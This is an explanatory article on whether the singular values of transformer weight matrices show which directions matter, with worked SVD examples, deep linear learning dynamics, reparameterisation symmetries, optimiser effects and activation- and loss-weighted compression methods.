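# Do singular values of neural network weight matrices show which directions matter?

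## What a singular value measures, and three meanings of importance

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into a sum of simple pieces and ranks them by size. The matrix's singular values are the sizes of these pieces. Engineers compress language models by removing the pieces with small singular values, and researchers who study fine-tuning compare a model's singular values before and after the extra training to see what changed. Both practices rest on the idea that a large singular value marks something the network depends on. In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, which makes such a before-and-after comparison on two language models, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) write that singular values "are often interpreted as the importance of different representational modes". Whether this interpretation is right depends on what "importance" means. The word has at least three meanings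 here, and they can rank the same pieces differently.

### The matrices inside a transformer

A neural network layer stores most of what it has learned in weight matrices. Its input is a list of numbers called an activation vector, x. The layer multiplies x by its weight matrix W and passes on the result, Wx, usually after another simple operation.

In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, every token (a word or a fragment of one) has its own activation vector, and each block of the model applies six main matrices. Four of them are used in attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. The query, key and value matrices each map a token's vector to a new vector, called its query, key or value. The match between one token's query and another token's key sets how much weight the second token's value gets in a mixture of values, and the attention-output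 matrix maps that mixture back into the first token's main vector. The other two matrices form the feed-forward part of the block, called the multilayer perceptron or MLP. The up-projection maps the vector into a wider space, often about four times as wide, a nonlinear function acts on each number there, and the down-projection maps the result back. Many recent models also have a gate matrix beside the up-projection. Each of these matrices is a linear map with its own SVD.

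### The decomposition, worked through

The SVD writes a matrix as

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vectors v₁, v₂, … are directions in the input space, all of length one and all at right angles to each other. The vectors u₁, u₂, … are directions in the output space with the same properties. The σ's are the singular values, never negative, largest first. One term σ·u·vᵀ is a mode, and the whole list of σ's is the matrix's spectrum. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, gives the formula for what happens to an input:

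Wx = σ₁(v₁ᵀx)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ᵀx)u₂ + …

So each mode takes the amount of x that lies along v, multiplies it by σ, and writes the answer along u. The online explainer *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* likens a mode to a neuron in an MLP, which also has an input direction and an output direction. The comparison holds up to a point: modes have no nonlinearity, and no two of them overlap. (Some papers write xW where others write Wx. In those papers the u's are the input directions and the v's the output directions.)

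Take the matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). The squared singular values are the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25). Multiplying that matrix by (1, 1) gives (45, 45), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (5, −5), so the eigenvalues are 45 and 5. Hence

- σ₁ = √45 ≈ 6.71, with v₁ = (1, 1)/√2
- σ₂ = √5 ≈ 2.24, with v₂ = (1, −1)/√2

The output directions come from u = Wv/σ. W sends (1, 1) to (3, 9) and (1, −1) to (3, −1), so u₁ = (1, 3)/√10 and u₂ = (3, −1)/√10. Multiplying out the modes gives a matrix with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5) for mode 1 and a matrix with rows (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) for mode 2. The two matrices add up to W.

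A singular value is therefore a gain. A unit-length input along v₁ comes out 6.71 units long, and one along v₂ comes out 2.24 units long. We calculated these gains from the four entries of W alone, without passing any input through the layer.

### What Eckart and Young proved

The usual measure of a matrix's size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The squared norm also equals the sum of the squared singular values, because it is the trace of WᵀW (the sum of its diagonal entries), and the perpendicular directions in the SVD cancel out of that trace, leaving only the σ² terms. In the example, the squared entries sum to 9 + 0 + 16 + 25 = 50, and the squared singular values sum to 45 + 5 = 50. Removing a mode reduces the squared norm by exactly its σ², so mode 1 accounts for 90% of the squared norm and mode 2 for 10%.

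The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. By the Eckart-Young theorem, the sum of W's first k modes is the closest matrix to W in the Frobenius norm among all matrices of rank k or less, and the squared error is the sum of the discarded σ²'s. In the example, the best rank-one approximation of W is mode 1, at a squared distance of 5, and every other rank-one matrix is further away.

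The proof in *Mathematics of Data Science* starts by writing the squared distance from W to any candidate B of rank k as ‖W‖² + ‖B‖² minus twice the trace of WᵀB. Von Neumann's trace inequality bounds that trace by the sum of the products of the two matrices' singular values, paired from largest to smallest. Substituting this bound and completing the square shows that the squared distance is at least the total of two sums, the squared differences between the top k singular values of W and those of B, and the squares of W's remaining singular values. The first sum is zero when B's singular values match the top k of W, but the second is the same for every B.

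The same truncated copy is also the best one in the operator norm, which measures the most that a matrix can stretch any input of length one. The error in this norm is σₖ₊₁, the first singular value left out. This version of the theorem does limit the change in outputs, since dropping everything after mode k moves Wx by at most σₖ₊₁ times the length of x. If the dropped singular values are practically zero, the layer's output barely changes. If they are merely smaller than the ones kept, the bound is loose, and the actual change can be anywhere below it.

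The theorem came out of psychology. In *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank*, Eckart and Young (1936) had in mind a table of people's scores on a set of tests, and they stated that their criterion meant "every element of the given matrix being given equal weight". They were much more cautious about whether the pieces of the decomposition could stand for real factors, such as separate abilities, that explain why people score differently. The singular values, which they called multipliers, did not fit the accepted postulates of factor theory. The best interpretation they could offer was that a squared multiplier, suitably scaled, might be the variance among the people times the variance among the tests.

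Weighting every entry equally is sensible for some matrices. *Mathematics of Data Science* applies the truncation to a photograph of 1,224 by 1,632 pixels, and a copy that keeps 100 of the 1,224 modes per colour channel looks very much like the original. A viewer cares about the pixels more or less evenly, so squared error over the entries roughly measures how bad the copy looks. The entries of a weight matrix, by contrast, matter only through what the layer does to its inputs and what the later layers do with the result.

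### Why the reading works for data

Much of the intuition that big singular values matter comes from principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of summarising data. The matrix in PCA holds observations, with one row per sample and one column per measured quantity, and the average of each column is subtracted. The variance of the data along the direction vᵢ is then σᵢ² divided by the number of samples. With 1,000 samples and a singular value of 100, the variance along that direction is 10. A large singular value in PCA therefore shows that the things sampled differ a lot from one another along that direction.

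Even with data, inferring that a direction matters because the data vary a lot along it requires an assumption. *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) lists among the method's assumptions that large variances have important structure, and calls this assumption strong and sometimes incorrect. One of its counterexamples is a person riding a Ferris wheel. The angle of the wheel alone describes the motion completely, but PCA on the recorded positions fails to recover it.

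Row j of a weight matrix holds the weights that produce the j-th output number, and σᵢ² is the sum of the squared dot products of the rows with vᵢ. A large singular value therefore means that the rows, taken together, have large components along vᵢ, and that the layer would respond strongly to an input in that direction. The rows are weights, not data samples, so the matrix doesn't show how often such inputs occur, or whether they occur at all.

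W arguably contains indirect information about the inputs, because training builds it from gradient steps. For a simple layer, each gradient is a sum of products between an error signal and an input that the layer received. *Zero Sum SVD* (Abbasi, Thrash and colleagues, 2026) points this out when explaining why gradients tend to have low rank. Training should therefore have strengthened directions that were common in the inputs and along which a response would reduce the error. This may well be true of some matrices in some models, but it is a claim about how training works and needs its own support, which neither PCA nor the Eckart-Young theorem can provide.

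### Three meanings of importance

"How important is this mode?" can mean three different things, and each has its own measurement.

Weight-space importance is how much of the matrix is lost when you remove the mode. It equals σ², which you can calculate from the matrix alone.

The output importance of a mode is how much deleting it changes the layer's outputs on real inputs. The deletion changes Wx by σ(vᵀx)u, so the average squared change is σ² times the average value of (vᵀx)², the squared component of the input along v. Computing this requires the matrix and a sample of activations.

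Loss importance is the change in the whole model's loss or in its accuracy on a task. Measuring it requires the rest of the network and a task to test the model on.

The two-by-two matrix shows how much these meanings of importance can differ. Suppose the two input numbers nearly always have opposite signs, so that the average squared strength of the inputs is 100 along v₂ = (1, −1)/√2 and only 1 along v₁. Deleting mode 1 then changes the output by 45 × 1 = 45 in average squared size, and deleting mode 2 changes it by 5 × 100 = 500. Mode 2 has only a tenth of the total squared singular value but accounts for most of the output's average squared size. Now suppose that the next layer uses only the part of the output that lies along u₁. Deleting mode 2 then has no effect on the loss, even though it still changes the output by 500. Mode 1 is again the one to keep, although the spectrum of W has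 not changed.

The Eckart-Young theorem establishes only the first kind of importance. Reading a spectrum as a ranking of what the model needs therefore requires knowing when the other two kinds follow from the first. For output importance, one sufficient condition is that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally strong in every direction. The average squared output error is then proportional to the squared Frobenius error, so the two rankings agree. Real activations rarely meet this condition. In their work on compressing language models, Abbasi and colleagues warn that directions that look negligible under a matrix norm can still shift a layer's typical outputs a great deal, and that these shifts compound from layer to layer.

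One response is to apply the Eckart-Young theorem to a different matrix. *Dobi-SVD* (2025) truncates a layer's outputs on a batch of text instead of its weights, and reports that this increases the loss less, based on a comparison at five layers and six truncation levels in Llama-2-7B. Truncating the outputs always gives an output error at least as low as truncating the weights, because a rank-k weight matrix produces outputs of rank at most k, and by Eckart-Young these can't be closer to the original outputs than the best rank-k approximation is. The theorem doesn't guarantee a lower loss, so the loss measurements are the informative part of the comparison.

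Matching outputs does not guarantee a good loss either. *IMPACT* (2025), another compression paper, argues that output-matching methods typically treat all activation dimensions alike, though some contribute more than others to the model's predictions. Unlike the other two kinds of importance, which are squared errors and cannot fall below zero, loss importance can be negative, because deleting a mode can lower the loss. The scoring rule that Abbasi and colleagues use allows for this.

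Hsu, Hua and colleagues (2022) ran the clearest early test of the common reading in *Language model compression with weighted low-rank factorization*. They took a 12-layer BERT, an older and much smaller language model, which they had trained to judge how similar two sentences are. They sorted each layer's singular values into ten groups by size, then deleted one group at a time from all the layers together and measured the drop in performance. Deleting the smallest tenth hurt performance about as much as deleting the second-largest tenth, whereas the damage should have shrunk steadily from the largest group to the smallest if singular values ranked importance to the loss. This shows that the ranking can fail, but the test covered only one model on one task, and because each cut ran through every layer at once, we can't tell which matrices caused the damage.

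In the same paper, Hsu and colleagues also compared plain SVD with a variant that gives extra weight to the parameters to which the task loss is most sensitive. Both methods kept a third of the ranks in BERT's transformer layers. The variant cannot have a smaller Frobenius error than plain SVD, which by the Eckart-Young theorem has the smallest error possible at a given rank. Yet the variant averaged 59.4 on a set of seven language tasks, against 42.9 for plain SVD and 84.1 for the uncompressed model. After further fine-tuning, the variant scored 82.2 and plain SVD 80.1, so retraining recovered most of what plain SVD had lost. How much a mode matters to the loss therefore depends partly on whether the model is retrained after the mode is removed.

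## Choosing the matrix: when theory supports the reading and when it fails

In a deep linear network, which is a chain of weight matrices with no nonlinear function between them, the weight-space, output and loss meanings of importance provably give the same ranking. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli worked out how such a network changes during training in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (2013). In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), they used the result to model how people acquire categories. Their work is the strongest theoretical support for reading singular values as importance. It also shows which matrix the singular values must come from, and in a transformer that matrix is often not stored in the model file.

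### Learning one mode at a time

Suppose a network with two weight matrices has output W₂W₁x and is trained by gradient descent on the squared error. If the inputs are white, meaning uncorrelated and with an average square of one in every direction, everything the network can learn is contained in the input-output correlation matrix. This is the average of yxᵀ over the training examples, where y is the desired output. Each mode of this matrix's SVD pairs an input pattern with an output pattern, and its singular value measures how strongly the two go together. I write this value as s to distinguish it from the σ's of the weights. In an example from the 2018 paper, the inputs are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, and the outputs are properties such as being able to move or having petals. One mode separates animals from plants. The modes that separate the canary from the salmon and the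 oak from the rose have smaller singular values, because each explains less of the data.

Suppose also that the weights start small and that the modes of both layers line up with the modes of the correlation matrix. Each mode then evolves independently of the others. If W₁ passes a mode with strength p and W₂ passes it with strength q, its end-to-end strength is a = pq and its share of the squared error is (s − pq)². Gradient descent changes p at the rate q(s − pq)/τ and q at the rate p(s − pq)/τ, where τ is a time constant that shrinks as the learning rate grows. If p and q start equal they stay equal, and a grows at the rate 2a(s − a)/τ. The solution is

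a(t) = s·exp(2st/τ) / (exp(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

where a₀ is the starting strength. The curve is S-shaped. Growth is slow at first, because each layer's gradient contains the other layer's tiny weight as a factor, and it levels off at s. A mode needs a time of roughly τ/s to get there, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the network learns strong modes first.

With τ = 1, a₀ = 0.01 and two modes of strength 4 and 1, the formula gives these values:

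| Time | Mode with s = 4 | Mode with s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 3.53 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.97 |

The strong mode is half learned at time 0.75 and the weak one at time 2.30. The times differ because the network is deep. Saxe and colleagues show that in a network with a single weight matrix, every mode closes its gap to s at the same rate.

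With white inputs, the average squared error is a constant plus the sum of the (s − a)² terms. Learning a mode completely therefore reduces the error by s², which is 16 for the strong mode above and 1 for the weak one, and deleting the learned mode adds s² back. In the end-to-end matrix W₂W₁, s² is also the learned mode's σ², so its weight-space importance equals its output importance.

If training stops early, the squared singular values still rank the modes correctly, but their proportions understate the importance of modes the network is still learning. At time 2, for example, the weak mode has a squared singular value of only 0.13, yet deleting it would raise the error by 0.58, from (1 − 0.36)² to 1.

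Saxe and colleagues also studied networks whose hidden layer is too narrow to hold every mode. Training has many fixed points there, but the only stable ones are those where the network keeps the strongest modes that fit. In this setting, gradient descent therefore produces the closest low-rank approximation to the correlation matrix, the same one given by Eckart-Young truncation.

### How much survives in real networks

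The argument requires linear layers and white inputs, but real activations are not white. It also requires alignment, meaning that each layer writes a mode along the same direction in which the next layer reads it. Otherwise, the modes mix. The argument is about the end-to-end map, and it carries over to W₁ alone only because gradient descent with small steps keeps p² − q² constant. If the strengths p and q both start near zero, both end near √s. In the example, each of the two matrices would finish with singular values 2 and 1, in the right order.

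In the 2013 paper, the same formula gave a reasonable approximation to the learning curves of a small network with a tanh nonlinearity, trained on 32 input patterns. The paper cautions that this probably depends on the problem, and that the solutions should not stay accurate once a network is well into its nonlinear regime.

In *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024) looked for the same behaviour in more practical systems. They trained an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recogniser and a 12-layer transformer language model, and took the SVD of the weight matrices throughout training. Much as in the linear theory, the large singular values grew disproportionately fast in all four systems, and the effective rank, a measure of how many modes the spectrum is spread over, fell in nearly every matrix.

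The layers did not align as the theory assumes. For each pair of neighbouring layers, Yunis and colleagues measured the overlap between the output directions of one layer and the equally ranked input directions of the next. The layers were not aligned at the start. A weak alignment appeared among the top modes soon after training began, then became more diffuse. The growth pattern therefore occurs without the alignment from which the theory derives it, and Yunis and colleagues acknowledge that some other mechanism may produce it. The pattern is an empirical regularity, and the theory does not prove that large singular values matter more in these networks.

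They tested this directly by removing either the top or the bottom half of the modes from every matrix except those in the final layer. Networks that kept the top half stayed close to the full model's loss and approximated the full model better than networks that kept the bottom half. This supports the reading, but only coarsely, because a ranking can order the halves correctly and still misorder smaller groups, as it did in Hsu and colleagues' test on BERT.

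Another of their experiments suggests that spectra do carry information about the data. A small network trained on correctly labelled images ended with low-rank inner layers. The same network trained on random labels ended with much higher-rank inner layers, although both versions fitted their training labels perfectly. Learning the shared structure of real categories apparently takes fewer strong modes than memorising arbitrary labels.

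Papers use different formulas for effective rank, so comparing their values requires checking which one each paper uses. The usual formula divides each singular value by the sum of them all, computes the entropy of the resulting fractions and takes its exponential. Yunis and colleagues leave out the exponential and divide by the rank, while some other papers use squared singular values. For a matrix with singular values 3 and 1, the usual formula gives 1.75, the squared version gives 1.38, and the entropy alone is 0.56.

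### One function, many spectra

The layers of a trained transformer need not be balanced, and without balance a single matrix can have almost any spectrum. For example, an attention head might have the value matrix diag(4, 1), with 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the output matrix diag(1, 1). Dividing the first row of the value matrix by 8 and multiplying the first column of the output matrix by 8 changes them to diag(0.5, 1) and diag(8, 1). Their product is still diag(4, 1), so the head computes the same function, but the direction that ranked first in the value matrix now ranks last.

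An attention head's value matrix can change without affecting the head's output, provided the output matrix changes to compensate. This works because the head takes a weighted sum of the values, and applying a matrix before or after that sum gives the same result. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write each head's value and output matrices as the product W_O·W_V. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W_V with Q·W_V and W_O with W_O·Q⁻¹ leaves this product unchanged. If W_V has full rank, then for any list of positive singular values, some Q gives W_V those values, even if they are all equal. The solution in the 2018 paper by Saxe and colleagues likewise determines the two layers only up to an invertible matrix between them. Small starting weights make that matrix close to a rotation, which doesn't change singular values.

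The MLP has a smaller version of this freedom. Some MLPs use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers by zero, and for any positive c the ReLU of cz is c times the ReLU of z. You can therefore multiply the weights going into a neuron by c and divide the weights coming out of it by c without changing the layer's output. The diagonal matrices above work here too, with the up-projection in place of the value matrix and the down-projection in place of the output matrix. General invertible matrices don't work, because they mix neurons and the ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Smoother functions such as GELU lack the scaling property, so an ordinary GELU layer doesn't have this freedom. A gated MLP has it even with such a function. In the usual design, the function acts only on the gate's output, and the result multiplies the up-projection's output number by number. The up-projection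 itself is linear, so you can multiply any of its rows by a nonzero number and divide the matching column of the down-projection by the same number.

Normalisation layers add another ambiguity. Before most weight matrices, a transformer rescales the activation vector to a standard size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Multiplying the columns of the next matrix by those gains, and setting the gains to one, gives the same function with a different matrix. With gains of 0.25 and 1, a stored matrix diag(2, 1) acts on the normalised vector as diag(0.5, 1), so the direction with the larger singular value becomes the one with the smaller. Training can also change a gain without changing the next matrix, which leaves the stored singular values the same. Yunis and colleagues left normalisation parameters out of their analysis and list this as a limitation. Some models also normalise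 after a matrix. Doubling the matrix then has practically no effect on the output, so only the ratios of its singular values can be informative.

The attention score between two tokens with activation vectors x and y is the dot product of a query and a key, (W_Q·x)ᵀ(W_K·y), which equals xᵀ(W_Qᵀ·W_K)y. The score therefore depends on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_Qᵀ·W_K. As with values and outputs, applying an invertible matrix to the queries and its inverse transpose to the keys leaves the score unchanged.

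Rotary position encoding, common in current language models, limits which changes to the queries and keys leave the attention scores the same. It groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. The score becomes xᵀ(W_Qᵀ·Rₙ·W_K)y, where Rₙ is the net rotation for two tokens n positions apart. A change to the queries and keys now has to cancel for every n, so its matrix must commute with every Rₙ. Because the speeds differ, the only matrices that do so act on each pair separately, with one rotation and one scale factor per pair. For a head with 128 coordinates, this reduces the number of adjustable values in an invertible matrix from 16,384 to 128, two for each of the 64 pairs.

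That is still enough to reorder a spectrum. For example, replacing the query matrix diag(4, 4, 1, 1) and an identity key matrix with diag(0.5, 0.5, 1, 1) and diag(8, 8, 1, 1) leaves every attention score unchanged. Rotary encoding also creates a different query-key product for each distance between tokens, and W_Qᵀ·W_K describes only distance zero.

Training makes some of these equivalent versions more likely than others. Gradient descent preserves whatever balance the layers start with, and weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, pulls them towards balance by making p² − q² decay exponentially. Two models trained by the same recipe may well have comparable spectra, matrix by matrix. But Adam, the long-standing default for language models, doesn't preserve the initial balance, because it rescales each weight's step separately, so the comparison depends on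 the recipe.

### What the optimiser and weight decay do

Muon, a newer optimiser, makes this dependence easy to see. Like other optimisers, it collects gradients into a momentum matrix, but before each step it sets all the singular values of that matrix to approximately one. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) cites the language model DeepSeek-V4 as an example of its use.

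They also rerun the deep linear theory with an idealised Muon, building on work by Vasudeva and colleagues. All modes now grow at the same speed until each reaches its own s. This takes time proportional to √s, so the weakest modes finish first. In suitable time units, an unfinished mode has end-to-end strength t² at time t. At time 1, the two modes with s = 4 and s = 1 both have strength 1, so the spectrum is flat. But deleting the strong mode at that moment would raise the squared error by 4² − 3² = 7, compared with 1 for the weak mode. If training continues to time 2, the strengths settle at 4 and 1, as under gradient descent. In the linear model, the optimiser therefore affects the reading only when training stops before convergence.

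The optimiser can also change which solution a network reaches. Dragutinović and colleagues built a toy task with seven input formats and seven output formats for the same four items, and trained on 14 of the 49 combinations. Gradient descent found a hidden layer of approximate rank 4, the true dimension of the task, and the network handled the unseen combinations. The idealised Muon fitted the training data equally well, but its hidden layer had a much higher effective rank and the network failed on the unseen combinations. The two spectra reflected different functions, so a change of coordinates does not explain every difference between optimisers.

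In most measurements on language models, Muon leaves flatter weight spectra than Adam. Wang and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model from ten random starts with each optimiser and compared the weight matrices on four measures of flatness. The Muon spectra were flatter from the beginning of training and nearly identical across starts. The Adam spectra fluctuated during training and depended heavily on the start, so the spectrum of a single Adam-trained model partly reflects its random seed. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) reports a similar contrast in the query, key and value matrices of a 0.5-billion-parameter model.

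Wang and colleagues link the difference to how often facts occur in the data. In their account, a frequent fact produces a large singular value in the gradient, and Muon removes that advantage by equalising the update's singular values. They tested this with synthetic biographies of more than 200,000 people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. Models trained with either Muon or Adam learned the frequent people well, but those trained with Muon did much better on the rare ones. If they are right, a large singular value in an Adam-trained matrix may partly reflect how often a fact appeared in the training data. This is fine for someone who cares about average loss, but it would mislead someone who wants to know whether the model can still recall rare facts after compression.

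A flatter spectrum does not by itself make a better model. Wang and colleagues also trained models with Muon on some matrices and Adam on the rest. Validation loss was 3.92 with Adam everywhere and 3.57 with Muon everywhere. Using Muon only on the value, output and MLP matrices recovered almost all of the gain, at 3.59. Using it only on the queries and keys reached just 3.89, even though Muon flattens their spectra too. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW (Adam with weight decay) in a small language model and a small image model. In the language model, AdamW collapsed the rank of the weights and did worse than Muon, but in the image model it caused no such collapse and did better.

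Goyal and Ramkumar (2026), in *Spectrally Targeted Muon*, separate the two effects more directly. They trained a 12-layer language model with variants of Muon that equalise only part of the momentum matrix's spectrum. A variant that left the few largest singular values alone and raised all the others to one came within 0.03 of Muon's loss of 3.28, although the directions it raised held only about 13% of the momentum's squared size. Variants that raised only the largest singular values did worse than a well-tuned AdamW. From these runs and others on images, they conclude that shrinking the update's largest singular values keeps the weight spectrum flat but isn't what lowers the loss. The small singular directions therefore carry signal that the model needs, at least in the updates.

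Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible result in *Spectral Allocation*. They used held-out text to measure the best step size along each singular direction of the momentum, and found that it was smallest along the top direction. Plain gradient descent takes its largest step there, Adam reduces this mismatch without removing it, and Muon takes equal steps in all of these directions. These findings concern the singular values of updates and don't automatically apply to those of finished weights, but they help explain why finished weights look so different between optimisers.

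Goyal and Ramkumar also measured how much of each update changes the weight matrix's singular values. Nearly all of the update rotates the singular vectors and leaves the singular values unchanged. This is not very surprising, because a 768-by-768 matrix has 589,824 entries and only 768 singular values, so even a random update would put only about 1/768 of its squared size into changing them. Still, it means that the singular vectors of any large matrix can rotate a long way while its singular values barely change.

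Weight decay affects the spectrum more directly, since it penalises the sum of squared entries, which equals the sum of squared singular values. Yunis and colleagues varied its strength in all four of their systems. More decay lowered the effective rank, until all the weights collapsed towards zero. It also narrowed the gap between the full model and the model without the bottom half of its modes, so strong weight decay makes the common reading more nearly true. They suggest that weight decay, in shrinking the weights, removes the modes that contribute least to reducing the loss. A moderate setting may change little in a short run, though. In Goyal and Ramkumar's experiments, AdamW reached a loss of 3.396 with weight decay and 3.397 without it.

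Weight decay combined with Muon also limits how large the singular values can grow. If every update has singular values of one, a step with learning rate η and decay λ takes the largest singular value from σ to at most (1 − ηλ)σ + η. This bound exceeds σ only when σ is below 1/λ, so with a decay of 0.1, no singular value can settle above 10, whatever the data. Implementations that rescale the updates change this limit. If several singular values are bunched near the limit, their sizes would mostly reflect the limit, so we could learn little from them about which of those modes matter more.

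### Which matrix to decompose

For values and outputs, the matrix to decompose is each head's product W_O·W_V. Yunis and colleagues, for simplicity, took the SVD of the whole stack of query, key and value matrices without splitting it into heads. The spectrum of such a stack mixes many sets of rows, each in coordinates that could be changed without affecting the model's output. In a model of width 4,096 with 128 coordinates per head, the product is a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix with at most 128 nonzero singular values, which can be found without decomposing the full matrix. QR factorisation splits W_O and W_Vᵀ each into a matrix with perpendicular unit columns and a 128-by-128 triangular matrix. Multiplying the triangular factor of W_O by the transpose of the triangular factor of W_Vᵀ gives a 128-by-128 matrix with the same nonzero singular values as the full product. Where several heads share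 one value matrix, each head still has its own product.

For queries and keys without rotary encoding, the matrix to decompose is W_Qᵀ·W_K for each head. With rotary encoding, it is W_Qᵀ·Rₙ·W_K, computed at several distances n that suit the question. A mode that ranks high between neighbouring tokens may rank low between tokens a thousand positions apart, so a claim that a head "uses" some direction should include the distance.

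The MLP's matrices can't be replaced by their product, because there is a nonlinear function between them. Fixing the scale of each neuron by convention works instead. A natural convention is to give each neuron's input and output weight vectors equal length, which is also the balance that gradient descent from small weights would produce. In a ReLU layer, this applies to the up- and down-projections. In a gated layer, it applies to the same two matrices, and the gate is left unchanged. An ordinary GELU layer needs no rescaling.

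Before any of these steps, normalisation gains should be folded into every matrix that takes the normalised vector as input: the query, key and value matrices in attention, and the up-projection and gate matrices in the MLP. Whether the gains are folded in matters less than treating all models the same way, since comparing a model with folded gains to one without would show differences that don't reflect how the models behave.

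Decomposing a single stored matrix still makes sense when the question is about the matrix as stored, such as how far it compresses on its own. Researchers can quickly check claims about what the model relies on by applying one of the function-preserving changes at random, confirming that the model's outputs stay the same up to rounding error, and repeating the analysis. If different modes now rank highest, the original ranking depended on the coordinates that training happened to produce.

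## Weighing each direction by the data and the loss

Once you have chosen which matrix to decompose, you can calculate how much each of its modes matters to the layer's outputs and, approximately, to the loss. Both calculations multiply the mode's squared singular value, σ², by factors that can't be determined from the weights alone. The common reading, that modes with larger singular values matter more, is reliable to the extent that these factors are similar for all modes.

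### The output error of one mode

The output importance of mode i is σᵢ² times the average squared component of the inputs along vᵢ. In matrix form, this is

output error = σᵢ² · vᵢᵀCvᵢ

Here C is the average of xxᵀ, which is the activation covariance without subtracting the mean. The mean stays in because deleting a mode also deletes its response to the average input. If you add that average response back as a constant, you lose only the variation around the mean, so the centred covariance is the right one.

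The squared errors from deleting several modes add up because the modes' output directions are at right angles. So if only k of W's own modes can be kept, keeping the k with the largest σᵢ²·vᵢᵀCvᵢ gives the smallest squared error in the outputs.

If W = diag(10, 1) and C = diag(0.001, 4), the inputs are very weak in the direction that W amplifies most. Deleting mode 1 causes a mean squared output error of 10² × 0.001 = 0.1, and deleting mode 2 causes one of 1² × 4 = 4. The error from deleting mode 2 is 40 times as large, even though mode 1 holds 99% of W's squared norm.

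Some image classifiers have many weight directions that their inputs barely reach. Garg, Koguchi and colleagues, in *Revealing the Utilized Rank of Subspaces of Learning in Neural Networks*, found the directions that a layer's inputs and outputs occupy and projected the weights onto them. In one layer of the classifier VGG11, they kept about 200 of 1,024 input directions, which changed the weight matrix a great deal without reducing accuracy. In the vision transformer ViT-L/16, the weight matrices had on average 81% of the maximum possible rank, but the data used only 20% of the maximum. Garg and colleagues cut that model to a quarter of its parameters, and after fine-tuning it was as accurate as before. The share of the maximum rank that the data uses varies a lot between models, and was 86% in the much smaller DeiT-Tiny.

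### The loss error

A small change δy in the output changes the loss by approximately gᵀδy + ½δyᵀHδy, where g is the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's output and H is the curvature, the matrix of second derivatives. For a deleted mode, the slope term averages to −σᵢuᵢᵀGvᵢ, where G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W. This term is zero if training has reached a minimum. If the curvature is also about the same for every input, what remains is

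loss error ≈ ½ · σᵢ² · vᵢᵀCvᵢ · uᵢᵀHuᵢ

The three factors are the mode's squared gain, the strength of the inputs along its input direction, and the sensitivity of the loss along its output direction.

In the example, let H = diag(100, 1). Deleting mode 1 now raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1 = 5, and deleting mode 2 raises it by ½ × 1 × 4 = 2. The order has reversed again and agrees with the singular values, but only because of the numbers chosen for H. With H = diag(10, 1), the increases would be 0.5 and 2.

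G is not exactly zero on any particular sample of text, and Abbasi and colleagues use it to build their score. They estimate the change in loss from setting a singular value σ to zero as −σ times the slope of the loss with respect to σ. A mode with a large singular value can therefore have a score near zero, or a negative score if the loss would fall as σ shrinks.

Deleting modes i and j together changes the loss by the sum of their separate effects plus σᵢσⱼ(vᵢᵀCvⱼ)(uᵢᵀHuⱼ), which can have either sign. Because of this cross term, adjusting the surviving modes can offset part of the increase in loss. Suppose two modes have singular values of 1, the loss has curvature 1 with respect to each singular value, and the cross term is 0.9. Deleting one mode raises the loss by 0.5, but also raising the other's singular value to 1.9 reduces that increase to 0.095.

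*SVD-Surgeon* (2026) scores each mode by the increase in loss that remains after the best adjustment of this kind. When the matrix of curvatures with respect to the singular values is close to the identity, the score is approximately σ²/2, which ranks the modes by singular value alone.

### Three ways to correct the decomposition

Researchers who compress language models have mostly built these factors into the matrix before decomposing it. Three well-known methods multiply W by an invertible matrix S, take the SVD of WS, drop its smallest singular values, and multiply the result by S⁻¹ to undo the scaling. They differ in how they choose S.

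Hsu and colleagues compute S from the Fisher information, which they estimate for each weight by averaging the squared gradient of the task loss over the training data. Ideally, each weight's squared error would count in proportion to its Fisher information, but minimizing the weighted sum of these errors has no closed-form solution. They therefore give all the weights that multiply the same input number a shared score, the sum of their Fisher values, and make S a diagonal matrix of the square roots of these scores.

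This simplification loses most of the information about outputs. For a single token, the gradient for a weight is the input it multiplies times the slope of the loss at the output it feeds. The squared gradients, summed over all outputs, equal the squared input times the total squared slope. The score therefore reflects how large an input is when the loss is sensitive, but not which outputs matter. In the example, suppose the average squared slopes equal the curvatures, 100 and 1, and don't depend on the input. Weight-by-weight scores would then give 5 and 2, as before. With the shared scores, WS is about diag(3.2, 20.1), so the method drops mode 1, which matters more to the loss. Hsu and colleagues list the shared scores as a limitation.

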